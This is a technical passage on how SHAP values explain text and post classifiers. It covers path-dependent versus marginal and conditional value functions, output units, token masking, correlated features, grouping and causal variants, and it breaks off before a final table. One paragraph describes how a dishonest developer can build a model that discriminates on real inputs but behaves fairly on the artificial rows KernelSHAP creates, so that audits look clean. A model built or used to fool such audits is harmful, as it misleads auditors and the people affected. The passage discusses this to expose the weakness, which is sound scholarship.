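Path-dependent values can also change when the model's predictions don't. A second tree could check pronouns first and sentiment second and still give every post the same output as before. If only the pronouns are known, the algorithm now first follows the post to the branch with 40 training posts, 30 of them negative, and then averages the two sentiment leaves, which gives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. If only the sentiment is known, it follows both branches of the pronoun test, and the average is 0.66.

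| | Sentiment | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that tests sentiment first | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Path-dependent, tree that tests pronouns first | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Marginal, either tree | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The ranking has reversed, even though the two trees give the same prediction for every possible post. The marginal values stay the same because they depend only on the model's outputs and the background posts.

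Chen and colleagues describe the path-dependent mode as a biased estimate of conditional SHAP. Conditional SHAP draws values for absent features from posts that match the known ones, and would give 0.27 and 0.19 here. Each tree gets one of the two intermediate coalitions right and the other wrong. Trees in a forest test features in different orders, so some of these errors may cancel out, but not necessarily. Small changes in the training posts can change which feature a tree tests first, so a shift in path-dependent values after retraining doesn't necessarily mean that the model's behaviour has changed.

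### Which mode and which units

SHAP's documentation gives the tree explainer's default mode as "auto", which means marginal if the analyst supplies background data and path-dependent otherwise. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date the change to version 0.47; before that, the documented default was marginal. The notes for the SHAP 0.53 release candidate list no further change. shapiq, another library for computing Shapley values, uses the path-dependent mode by default. A paper that reports "TreeSHAP values" without mentioning background data or a software version therefore leaves readers unsure which mode was used.

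The units also depend on the model, because the tree explainer explains a model's raw output by default. For a random forest from scikit-learn, a standard Python library, that output is a probability, and the explainer returns separate values for each class. For a two-class model from XGBoost or LightGBM, another boosted-tree library, the output is in log-odds. Analysts can ask for probabilities instead, but only in the marginal mode.

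A SHAP value of 1.0 in log-odds can take a probability from 0.50 to 0.73 or from 0.95 to 0.98, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed change in probability. Converting each value separately doesn't solve this. If the leaves in the example held log-odds (−1.39, 2.20 and 0 in place of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5), the base value would be −0.17, and the marginal SHAP values would be 1.60 for sentiment and 0.77 for pronouns. The base value and the two SHAP values add up to 2.20, which converts to the correct probability of 0.9, but converting 1.60 by itself gives 0.83, which is meaningless here.

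KernelSHAP explains whatever the analyst's function returns, often a probability. It can also report log-odds, but it averages the probabilities over the background posts before converting them. In the example, this gives 1.59 and 0.85 instead of 1.60 and 0.77. So two sets of marginal SHAP values in log-odds can differ slightly even without sampling error.

Researchers don't always state the units of the explanations they publish. In *Interpretable and High-Performance Hate and Offensive Speech Detection*, Babaeianjelodar, Prudhvi and colleagues (2022) trained XGBoost to sort tweets into hate speech, offensive speech and neither. Their features included VADER scores, parts of speech and hashtag counts, and they used the SHAP library's tree explainer. They give 1.19 as the degree to which one tweet belongs to the hate class. No probability can exceed 1, so this is presumably a raw score. The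 probability of each class depends on the raw scores of all three, so readers can't calculate the model's probability of hate speech from 1.19 alone.

### When the units are words

A transformer takes the text of a post as input, not features such as a pronoun count, so SHAP hides parts of the post itself. The library's text masker splits the post into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and SHAP's documentation lists a setting for the placeholder that replaces hidden tokens. The value function is the model's output for the partly hidden post. The base value is now the output for a post with every token hidden, instead of an average over background posts.

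This makes the explanation depend on how the transformer handles text with missing words. Hiding "horrible" and "nurse" in the invented tweet leaves "The queue was … but my … was great!" The gaps also affect how the transformer processes "but" and "great". If it learned to classify from complete posts, it has had no training on posts with so many gaps. Its output may change because the input is unusual as well as because the two words are missing, and SHAP attributes the combined effect to the words.

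Posts also have more tokens than most of these classifiers have hand-designed features. A tweet of 30 tokens has about a billion coalitions. The library's Partition explainer reduces the computation by grouping the tokens into a hierarchy, such as words within phrases and phrases within sentences. It divides the credit between the largest groups first and then within each group, which gives Owen values.

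Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these outputs for the tweet's first sentence:

| Visible text | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| "The queue was horrible" | 0.10 |
| "but my nurse was great!" | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.70 |

The first half lowers the output by 0.40 if it is added first and by 0.20 if it is added second, so it gets the average, −0.30. The second half gets 0.50. The explainer then divides the −0.30 among smaller pieces of the first half, with the second half either fully visible or fully hidden. It never evaluates "horrible" together with an arbitrary selection of words from the other half. With a balanced hierarchy, the number of model evaluations grows only with the square of the number of tokens, according to SHAP's documentation. For 30 tokens, that is on the order of 900 evaluations instead of a billion.

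Hiding whole phrases also leaves more natural text than hiding scattered words, at least near the top of the hierarchy. But the credit each word gets can depend on how someone chose to group the words. Grouping makes no difference for linear models, because they have no interactions to divide.

The Partition explainer often leaves some credit with groups of features instead of dividing it all among individual ones. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer*, this works well for text, where a continuous phrase is a sensible unit, but can be undesirable for tables of features. The library's text display also merges small groups of tokens with strong joint effects, according to SHAP's documentation. Grouping is useful for negation. For example, the classifiers that Shanto and colleagues tested often classified "not without its advantage" as negative. A single value for the phrase would show which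 way it pushed the prediction, whereas separate values for "not" and "without" would be hard to interpret.

The same group used token masking to explain their transformers and found that words like "excellent", "captivating" and "boring" contributed to the predictions. This is reassuring but weak evidence that the explanations are accurate, because almost any method that works at all would pick out such words in film reviews.

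The units can also be larger than words. In *Reading Between the Signs*, Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025) used up to 30 of a person's posts and replies on a Dutch youth forum to predict whether that person would later write a post expressing suicidal thoughts or behaviour. They treated each post or reply as one unit for SHAP. They measured how evenly the credit was spread using normalised entropy, which is 0 when one post has all the credit and 1 when every post has the same amount. The average was 0.90, so they conclude that predictions typically draw on many posts instead of one dominant post.

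That conclusion may be too strong for people with short histories, and half the people in the dataset had three or fewer posts and replies. With two posts, an entropy of 0.90 means the credit is split about 68 to 32, so one post can have twice as much as the other.

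## What goes wrong when features are correlated

If the features of posts were independent, marginal and conditional SHAP would give the same values. Pronoun count would be unrelated to sentiment, for example, so it wouldn't matter whether we drew a missing sentiment value from all the background posts or only from those with a similar pronoun count. In practice the features are correlated, mostly because longer posts have more of everything. Both methods still start at the same base value and end at the same prediction, but they estimate the model's output differently when only some of the features are known, so they divide the credit differently.

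### Three answers for one post

The tree trained on 100 posts output 0.9 for a negative post with four pronouns. That is 0.46 above the base value of 0.44, and SHAP divides this difference between sentiment and pronouns.

Conditional SHAP averages the classifier's output over the posts that match the known feature, which gives 0.80 when we know only the sentiment and 0.725 when we know only the pronouns. Sentiment adds 0.36 if it comes first and 0.175 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.2675. Pronouns add 0.285 if they come first and 0.10 if they come second, so their SHAP value is 0.1925.

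| | Output with only sentiment known | Output with only pronouns known | SHAP value of sentiment | SHAP value of pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Marginal SHAP | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.2675 | 0.1925 |

Pronouns get 15% of the credit from path-dependent TreeSHAP, 30% from marginal SHAP and 42% from conditional SHAP. Conditional SHAP gives them more than marginal SHAP does because pronoun count is correlated with sentiment: 75% of posts with three or more pronouns are negative, compared with 40% of all posts. Marginal SHAP credits the pronoun count only for its direct effect in the tree, while conditional SHAP also credits it for what it indicates about sentiment. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the credit for this correlation to sentiment alone, because this tree tests sentiment first.

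All four combinations of sentiment and pronouns occur in the training posts, so neither method has to create an unrealistic post here. The two methods differ more when a model ignores one of the features or when some combinations never occur.

### Credit for features the model never uses

Suppose a model's output is f = x₁, where x₁ is a post's pronoun count, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The model ignores the post's word count, x₂, which is measured the same way and has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. We want to explain the output for a post with x₁ = x₂ = 1. The base value is 0 and the prediction is 1.

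Marginal SHAP assigns 1 to the pronoun count and 0 to the word count, because changing the word count never changes the output. Conditional SHAP also credits the word count for the information it carries about the pronoun count. If the relationship between the two features is linear, posts one standard deviation longer than average have pronoun counts that are, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Learning the word count first therefore raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, and then learning the pronoun count adds only 0.2.

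| Order | Pronouns add | Word count adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns first | 1.0 | 0 |
| Word count first | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Conditional SHAP value | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for any linear model with two features on this scale. If the weights are b₁ and b₂ and the correlation is r, then

conditional SHAP value of x₁ = b₁x₁ + (r/2) × (b₂x₁ − b₁x₂).

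The first term is the marginal SHAP value. The second is the credit that correlation moves between the features, which is zero when r is zero. When the weights are 1 and 0, a correlation of 0.8 moves 0.4 of credit from the pronoun count to the word count.

The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI). Marginal SHAP gave BMI no credit. When BMI was included in the explanation, conditional SHAP gave it some credit, and the other features' shares fell. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the measurements, but conditional SHAP gave nonzero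 values to the other seven.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what a validator wants to know. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that someone who removes a sensitive feature from a model might see that it still gets credit and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues point out that the same credit can reveal a proxy. For example, if a platform removed the author's age from a classifier of posts but kept vocabulary features that reveal it, a nonzero conditional SHAP value for age would be a useful warning, provided the validator didn't read it as proof that age is an input.

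Conditional SHAP is also harder to compute, because for every coalition it needs an estimate of how the absent features vary given the known ones. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the obvious method, averaging over background posts that match the known values exactly, fails when feature values are rare. If only one post has a compound score of exactly 0.69, the average output given that score is already the model's prediction for that post. If every feature value is unique in this way, the first feature added gets all the credit, and averaging over the possible orders gives every feature the same SHAP value, regardless of how the model uses it.

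Analysts can count near matches instead, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the results depended on how close a match had to be. Analysts can also assume a particular statistical distribution, which may not fit the data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) tested an estimator that gives confidence intervals, ranges meant to contain the true value at a stated rate. In simulations, the intervals for two correlated features became unreliable as the correlation approached 0.9, where the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP matters most. The intervals for an independent feature remained accurate.

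### Posts that cannot exist

Marginal SHAP avoids this estimation problem by filling in absent features with values from any background post. The nurse tweet has 15 words, three first-person pronouns and a type-token ratio of 0.87. If we keep only its pronoun count and take the rest from a two-word reply, we get an impossible post with two words and three pronouns. Keeping only the type-token ratio also gives an impossible post, because the ratio of a two-word post is either 0.5 or 1.

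Features that are calculated from each other make such rows almost unavoidable. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the other two. Almost any row that takes the third feature from a different input breaks this rule. A classifier of posts has the same problem if its features include the word count, the pronoun count and the pronoun rate, or VADER's three proportions, which must add up to 1.

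The classifier still returns a number for an impossible post, because a tree sends every row to some leaf. Suppose half the training posts are long, have many pronouns and should get an output of 0.9, and the other half are short, have few pronouns and should get 0.1. One test on either feature separates the groups perfectly, so chance determines which feature each tree in a random forest uses. If 70 of 100 trees test the pronoun count and 30 test the word count, all 100 agree about every real post. But for a post with many pronouns and few words, 70 trees return 0.9 and 30 return 0.1, so the forest's output is 0.66. That number comes from how many trees happened to test each feature, not from any data about such posts.

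These outputs affect marginal SHAP's explanations. For a long post with many pronouns, the prediction is 0.40 above the base value. Marginal SHAP attributes 0.28 of this to pronouns and 0.12 to the word count, the same 70 to 30 split as the trees. A second forest with a 50 to 50 split would make the same predictions for all real posts, but marginal SHAP would give each feature 0.20. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.20 for both forests because it never uses the impossible rows.

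Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, trained random forests on 200 points with two features that had a correlation of 0.9. The outcome depended only on the first feature. Where there was data, the forests' predictions followed the first feature. In the corners with no data, where one feature was high and the other low, the predictions also changed with the second feature, because each tree's output there came from points at one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature the tree had split on. Neural networks' predictions in these corners varied widely from one trained network to the next.

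They then tested how this affects permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the rows and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. They give the example of a dataset that records sex and pregnancy, in which shuffling produces pregnant men. In simulations with ten features, they made the first two strongly correlated and gave the first five equal effects on the outcome. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose true effect was 20% larger. Linear models ranked the features correctly because they extrapolate in a straight line and the simulated outcome was also linear.

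The size of this bias doesn't carry over from permutation importance to SHAP, but its cause does, because marginal SHAP also evaluates the model on mixed rows. In *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) had the same problem when they tried to define an importance measure unaffected by correlation. Their preferred quantity required predictions in regions with no data, where any estimate is likely to be poor. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also described methods that shuffle features freely as flawed because of extrapolation.

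A dishonest developer can exploit the impossible rows that KernelSHAP creates. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes an attack in which a model discriminates on real inputs but behaves differently on these rows, so that its explanations look fair. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) explains that this works because marginal SHAP will give different explanations for two models that are identical on realistic data and differ only elsewhere.

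Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) reported a similar result with census data in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The original and retrained networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the average marginal SHAP value for sex fell to zero after retraining. Conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both networks. The zero may accurately describe how little the retrained network responds to that input, but it doesn't show that the predictions have become less biased, since other features can stand in for sex.

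### How a near-copy lowers a feature's rank

Correlated features also share credit, so a feature can fall in the ranking because the analyst added another one like it. The earlier example with 100 posts shows how this works for conditional SHAP. Suppose we add a second sentiment tool that always agrees with the first about whether a post is negative. Once we know one tool's answer, the other adds nothing, so each tool gets credit only in the orders where it comes before the other. The formula in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives these conditional SHAP values:

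| | With one sentiment tool | With two that always agree |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, first tool | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Sentiment, second tool | | 0.15 |
| Pronouns | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Pronouns have now replaced sentiment as the top feature on the chart, even though their SHAP value has gone down. The two sentiment scores together get 0.30, which is more than the single score had before.

Conditional SHAP can credit the second tool even if the model doesn't use it, because any column that carries information about the model's inputs can receive credit. The ranking therefore depends on which columns the analyst includes. The paper warns that two fairness audits of the same model could produce different numbers for this reason alone.

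With marginal SHAP, the result depends on how the model uses the copies. If it uses only the first tool, the second gets zero and nothing else changes. If half the trees in a forest use one tool and half use the other, the first tool's 0.32 splits into 0.16 each, just above the 0.14 for pronouns. If three tools each appear in a third of the trees, each gets 0.11 and all three rank below pronouns. Utsa's anxiety classifier had six sentiment features among its 13, though they were not exact copies. In a classifier like that, every sentiment feature could rank low even if sentiment as a whole contributed a lot.

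Features can affect each other's credit without being near-copies. In a simulation by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, a linear model had weights of 1, 2 and 3, and every feature of the input was one standard deviation above average. With independent features, the SHAP values equal the weights. If the last two features have a correlation of 0.8, Rozenfeld's formula gives them conditional SHAP values of 2.4 and 2.6 instead of 2 and 3. The model relies on the third feature 50% more than on the second, but the explanation makes them look almost equal.

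Shapley values split credit among correlated features because they average each feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) contrasts them with a measure that counts only what a feature adds after all the others, and notes that Shapley values spread shared information over the correlated features. *MinShap* (2026) illustrates the downside with a chain in which one variable influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third affects the outcome directly. Once we know the third, the first two add nothing to a prediction of the outcome, but they can still have positive Shapley values. An analyst choosing a short list of features for a new classifier could therefore keep several that the classifier doesn't need.

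One way to measure a feature's importance is to count only what it adds after all the others are included. Verdinelli and Wasserman note that this measure falls towards zero as the feature's correlation with the others rises, however strong its effect.

### The dispute over the value function

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional averages, which KernelSHAP approximated with marginal averages. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treated this as an error and tried to correct it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that marginal averages were the right definition and that such corrections made SHAP worse.

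Aas and colleagues simulated data for which they could compute the true conditional SHAP values, then measured how far each method was from them. With three features and a linear model, KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent, but all of their conditional methods beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Their most demanding test had ten features with skewed distributions and an XGBoost model. The mean absolute errors were:

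| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Conditional, assuming normal distributions | 0.377 |
| Conditional, weighting similar rows | 0.307 |
| Conditional, combining these two | 0.199 |

The combined method gave more weight to similar rows when up to three features were known. When more were known, it assumed normal distributions, because close matches become scarce as features are added. TreeSHAP performed barely better than KernelSHAP, although it was supposed to account for some of the dependence between features.

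They also explained a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 bank account features, which they combined into 12 groups. For one customer, KernelSHAP found that one group lowered the predicted risk more than any other, while their combined method found that the same group raised it the most. Nobody knows the true values for this customer, so the example shows that the choice of method can matter a great deal but not which explanation is right.

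Janzing and colleagues begin by distinguishing a property of the world from the number a program receives as input. An author's anxiety may affect both the length of a post and its pronouns, but the classifier receives only the counts. We can find the effect of one count by setting it to a chosen value and leaving the other inputs alone. Setting one input doesn't affect the others, so they should keep their usual distribution, and marginal SHAP therefore draws their values from all the background posts. This argument doesn't require knowing what causes what outside the program, because within the program the inputs certainly cause the output.

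Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed. He shows that with two features, conditional SHAP values are the average of two causal accounts, one in which the pronoun count influences the word count and one in which the influence runs the other way. In his view, this treats correlation as causation. The objection is strong against reading conditional SHAP values as effects, but weaker against reading them as measures of what each feature reveals about the prediction, which requires no causal claim.

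He regards the impossible inputs that marginal SHAP creates as a practical problem, caused by sparse data or poor extrapolation, which analysts can often reduce. That seems right for posts that are rare but possible. But a two-word post can't contain three pronouns, so a classifier can't learn to handle one from any amount of extra data.

Janzing and colleagues supported their argument with simulations and an experiment on smartphone sensor data, all with linear models. They took the correct attribution to be a feature's weight times its distance from the average, and marginal SHAP came much closer to it than conditional SHAP. But this formula is the marginal SHAP value of a linear model, just as the standard that Aas and colleagues used was the conditional SHAP value, so each group assumed the definition it was defending. KernelSHAP's error of 1.182 therefore measures its distance from conditional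 SHAP and is not an independent reason to prefer conditional SHAP.

Frye and colleagues devised a test that favours neither marginal nor conditional SHAP in advance. They generated 10,000 rows with 20 features each. In 99% of the rows, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value. A tree-based outlier detector found all of these unusual rows. The first five features made them unusual, so a correct explanation had to give those features the five largest SHAP values. Marginal SHAP failed in about a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two thirds with the most noise. Conditional SHAP failed far less often.

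The failures occurred because mixing two ordinary rows creates a row with an unusual combination of features, which the detector is built to flag. This is good evidence against using marginal SHAP for detectors of unusual combinations, which might include some bot detectors, but it is less informative about classifiers that mostly add up separate signals. The researchers also knew the true distribution of the data, so their conditional SHAP values had none of the estimation error that an analyst working with real posts would face.

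In another experiment, they predicted whether people had used LSD from whether they had used ten other drugs. They trained a random forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of these features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional SHAP values of a single forest trained on all ten features, but not with its marginal SHAP values. Conditional SHAP can thus indicate which features are informative about an outcome, if the model is good enough.

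Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither method is right in general. They recommend marginal SHAP for explanations that are "true to the model" and conditional SHAP for explanations that are "true to the data". To illustrate the first case, they trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default on a loan, then replaced each applicant's features with the averages one at a time, in the order SHAP ranked them. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal SHAP ranking than the conditional one. This was partly guaranteed, because in a linear model, replacing a feature with its average changes the output by exactly its marginal SHAP value.

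Marginal SHAP explanations also may not help someone whose post was flagged. Deleting "my" from a tweet changes the pronoun count, the word count and possibly the type-token ratio. Marginal SHAP describes the effect of changing one of these while the others stay the same, which this deletion cannot do.

For the second purpose, they used gene activity in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP, because it also assigned importance to genes that the model didn't use. Marginal SHAP did about as well when they switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated features. By this reasoning, researchers who use a classifier to study how rumours or anxious posts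 are written should worry about the features their model left out, which marginal SHAP won't show.

The uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen a value function, so it can't settle the dispute. Sundararajan and Najmi propose filling in absent features from one chosen baseline row, and they prove a separate uniqueness result for this method. The method gives no credit to features the model doesn't use, but it still combines values from different rows, which can create impossible inputs.

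*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* calls the choice a catch-22 and uses it to question whether Shapley values are suitable for explaining models at all. Chen, Janizek and colleagues respond that two methods can both be meaningful if they answer different questions. That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it only helps readers if they know which question a chart answers, and many papers leave this out.

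Researchers still disagree about whether marginal or conditional SHAP is the standard version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional SHAP as standard and does not consider marginal SHAP. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) sets out the arguments for both and mainly uses conditional averages. KernelSHAP still computes marginal values, so someone who learns about SHAP from recent papers and then runs the library may get a different quantity from the one they read about.

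### How much the choice changes in practice

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) measured the effect on real datasets, using a method that separates what a feature does alone from what it does in combination with others. Like SHAP, the method has to sample values for some features. The study explained 20 predictions of a random forest for each dataset, first with marginal sampling and then with values from the 20, 50 or 200 most similar rows. It compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

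For insurance records, tau was 0.80 to 0.82, so about 90% of pairs of features stayed in the same order. For California house prices, it was 0.47 to 0.58, so roughly a quarter of the pairs switched order. Between 50% and 93% of the top three features stayed the same, depending on the dataset and settings. The largest changes involved strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude. Marginal sampling remained the study's default, partly because it was better at finding the truly interacting pair of features in simulated data with correlations.

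Some of the disagreement in a comparison like this can be random. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated marginal and conditional calculations five times each on a diabetes dataset without changing the models. Two runs agreed on the top three features in 83.9% of comparisons for conditional SHAP and 77.0% for marginal SHAP. The paper cautions that the two estimators had different settings, so the gap doesn't show that conditioning makes explanations more stable. But because two runs of the same method often disagree, one marginal run and one conditional run could differ even if the choice of value function had no effect.

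None of these datasets consists of posts. Hand-designed features are often related by exact arithmetic, and several may measure the same thing, so the effect could be at least as large as for California house prices. It could also be small for a classifier that relies mainly on features unrelated to length.

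## Ways of handling correlated features and what they cost

No remedy removes every problem that correlated features cause. Some change how SHAP is calculated, while others replace SHAP or the classifier.

### Treating related features as one player

A player in Shapley's formula can be a group of features. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) divide the features into groups and give each group one SHAP value. The features in a group are then either all known or all absent.

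In the earlier example with 100 posts, adding a second sentiment tool that always agreed with the first changed the conditional SHAP values. Grouping the two tools reverses the change:

| | One tool | Two tools, separate | Two tools, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.27 | 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Pronouns | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Adding up the separate values afterwards is not enough, because it still gives sentiment 0.30. The results differ because SHAP splits each interaction equally among the players involved. Suppose three features interact and two of them belong to the same group. As separate players, those two together get two thirds of the interaction, but as a single player they get half. When only two features interact, both calculations give the same answer.

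Jullum and colleagues prove that the two calculations agree if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of functions, one for each group. In their simulations with ten features, the gap between the two calculations grew with the correlation between groups, while strong correlation within groups had little effect on it. They also report a large gap for a nonlinear model with independent features. That model's interactions involve only pairs of features, so the exact values should agree, and the gap is probably sampling error.

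Grouping also prevents some of the impossible posts that marginal SHAP creates. If the word count, pronoun count, pronoun rate and type-token ratio form one group, their values always come from the same post and can't contradict each other. Adding up the features' separate SHAP values afterward doesn't fix this problem, because the model has already run on the impossible posts.

Grouping features also greatly reduces the computation, since fifty features have about 10¹⁵ coalitions while five groups have only 32. But it hides how much each feature in a group contributed. In a car insurance example, Jullum and colleagues combined 23 features into three groups and found that one driver's track record greatly raised his predicted chance of a claim. He had ten penalty points and a recently revoked licence, and the group's value doesn't show which mattered more.

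Analysts can group features by meaning or by correlation. Aas and colleagues grouped the features of their mortgage model by correlation, using Kendall's tau to measure how closely two features rank the same customers. They repeatedly merged the closest clusters, judging the distance between two clusters by their least correlated pair of features. They then added the separate SHAP values in each cluster, so their totals can differ from true group values. The SHAP library's Partition explainer can instead use the hierarchy produced by such merging to compute Owen values. In the example above, each sentiment tool would get 0.13 and pronouns would keep 0.19.

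Basu and Maji (2020), in *Multicollinearity Correction and Combined Feature Effect in Shapley Values*, try to stop correlated features from splitting the credit for a shared effect. When calculating one feature's value, they adjust the other features to remove their linear correlation with it. In a boosted-tree model of house prices, adding a near-copy of one feature changed its SHAP value from −273 to −138. After the correction, the original had −276 and the copy −275. However, the corrected values no longer add up to the prediction minus the base value, and adding them counts the same effect twice. The correction also handles only linear relationships between numeric features.

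### Eleven groups of features in Reddit comments

Goyal and colleagues grouped features to explain XGBoost classifiers that predicted which Reddit comments a community would upvote. They combined more than 80 features into 11 groups by meaning. For example, the prosociality group contains scores for agreement, politeness and support, and the affective group contains VADER's compound score and LIWC's positive and negative emotion categories. They don't specify whether they added or averaged the values within each group.

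The researchers averaged the signed SHAP values over the test comments for each topic. Prosocial language had the highest average of any group in advice communities, at +0.121, but averaged −0.056 in gaming, −0.048 in science and −0.029 in politics. First-person singular pronouns averaged +0.098 in advice and −0.070 in science. The researchers conclude that communities reward different kinds of language, and that a single model for all of them would misjudge many comments.

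The signs of the mean SHAP values are weaker evidence than they appear that prosocial language helps a comment. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP values average zero over the background posts, whether its weight is positive or negative. With conditional SHAP, the average is zero for any model. A positive mean over the test comments may therefore only reflect how those comments differ from the background data. Comparing the SHAP values of comments with high and low prosociality scores would give a more direct answer.

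The effects are also small. If the values are in log-odds, which is the tree explainer's default for XGBoost, a SHAP value of +0.121 would raise a predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.53.

Goyal and colleagues tested the stability of their rankings in three ways. They split the data into five parts, trained five models, each with a different part left out, and compared the resulting rankings of the groups. The average rank correlation was 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings, and the lowest was 0.79. The average correlation between communities on the same topic was 0.71. The average overlap between lists of the top five groups was 0.82, measured as the number of groups on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists that share four of their five groups would score 0.67, so most pairs of lists differed by one group at most.

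These results make it unlikely that the rankings came from chance in one data split. But any two of the five models shared three quarters of their training data, and an error in how SHAP divides credit among features could recur in all of them. The tests therefore don't support the paper's suggestion that the models learned "genuine community norms" rather than spurious correlations.

Grouping by meaning also leaves correlations between groups. A comment such as "Thanks, that was really helpful" would probably raise both the prosociality and the affective scores. The classifiers in the main experiments also received sentence embeddings, which are in none of the 11 groups. If the explained classifiers received them too, SHAP may have assigned the embeddings some of the credit for polite language.

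### Estimating how the absent features vary

Analysts who want to keep correlated features separate can use conditional SHAP values, but most SHAP software doesn't compute them. The R package *shapr*, which also has a Python version, offers many ways to estimate them (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025).

The simplest method Aas and colleagues proposed assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution. The program calculates each feature's average and the correlations between features, then uses a standard formula to find the distribution of the absent features given the present ones. Suppose pronoun count and word count have a correlation of 0.8, and a post's pronoun count is one standard deviation above average. The program then draws word counts from a normal distribution centred 0.8 standard deviations above average, with 0.6 times the usual spread.

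Counts of hashtags or pronouns don't follow a normal distribution, because many posts have none and counts can't be negative. A method that assumes a normal distribution can therefore produce a post with −0.7 hashtags. The Gaussian copula method reduces this problem by converting each feature's values to ranks and the ranks to a normal scale. It draws absent values on that scale and converts them back, so every feature stays within its original range. But all posts without hashtags still share one rank, which creates a spike that a normal distribution can't reproduce. Aas and colleagues note that categorical features are even harder for both methods to handle.

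Their third method assumes no particular distribution. It measures how far each training post is from the explained post on the known features, gives closer posts more weight, and fills in the absent features with values from the weighted posts. The weight is exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. With σ = 0.1, the value they used in several experiments, a post at a distance of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.61 and one at 0.3 gets 0.01. If σ is very large, every post gets the same weight and the result is marginal SHAP.

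This method did best when the simulated data formed two separate clusters, which a normal distribution describes badly. It works poorly when many features are known, because few posts match on all of them. If a fifth of posts match on any one feature and the features are independent, 10,000 posts provide about 80 matches on three features and fewer than one on six. Correlation slows the decline, but a classifier with 13 features still has many coalitions with too few similar posts. Analysts can accept less similar posts, but Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* that this weakens the dependence the analysts are trying to preserve.

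They also tested regression methods, which learn to predict the classifier's output from the known features alone. The training examples are real posts with some features left out, so the classifier never has to process an impossible post. A tree-based regression also needs no assumption about how many posts have zero hashtags. But with 13 features, a separate regression for each coalition would require 8,190 models. The alternative is a single regression that marks absent features with a special value.

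Olsen and colleagues recommend assuming that the features follow a normal or similar distribution when that is nearly correct. Otherwise, they recommend a regression similar in form to the model being explained, or a generative model, which learns to produce realistic values for the absent features. Regression methods take a long time to train but then produce explanations quickly, while methods that sample absent values train quickly but explain slowly. For a classifier that relies on hashtag and pronoun counts, this advice favours regression or a generative model.

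Even with a perfect estimate of the conditional distribution, which keeps SHAP from testing the classifier on impossible posts, SHAP still gives credit to features the classifier ignores, and a near-copy of a feature can still lower that feature's rank.

### Using causal knowledge

An analyst who knows which features influence others can include this in the calculation. *Asymmetric Shapley values* does this by dropping the symmetry requirement and using only the feature orders in which causes come before their effects. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that an analyst who knows only one cause can still put it first and use every possible order of the remaining features.

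*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) changes the value function instead. It uses the model's expected output if someone set the known features to their values and the effects spread to the other features. Each feature therefore gets credit for both its direct effect on the prediction and its effect through other features.

For the negative post with four pronouns, the classifier's output was 0.46 above the base value. The two methods divide this as follows under three different causal assumptions:

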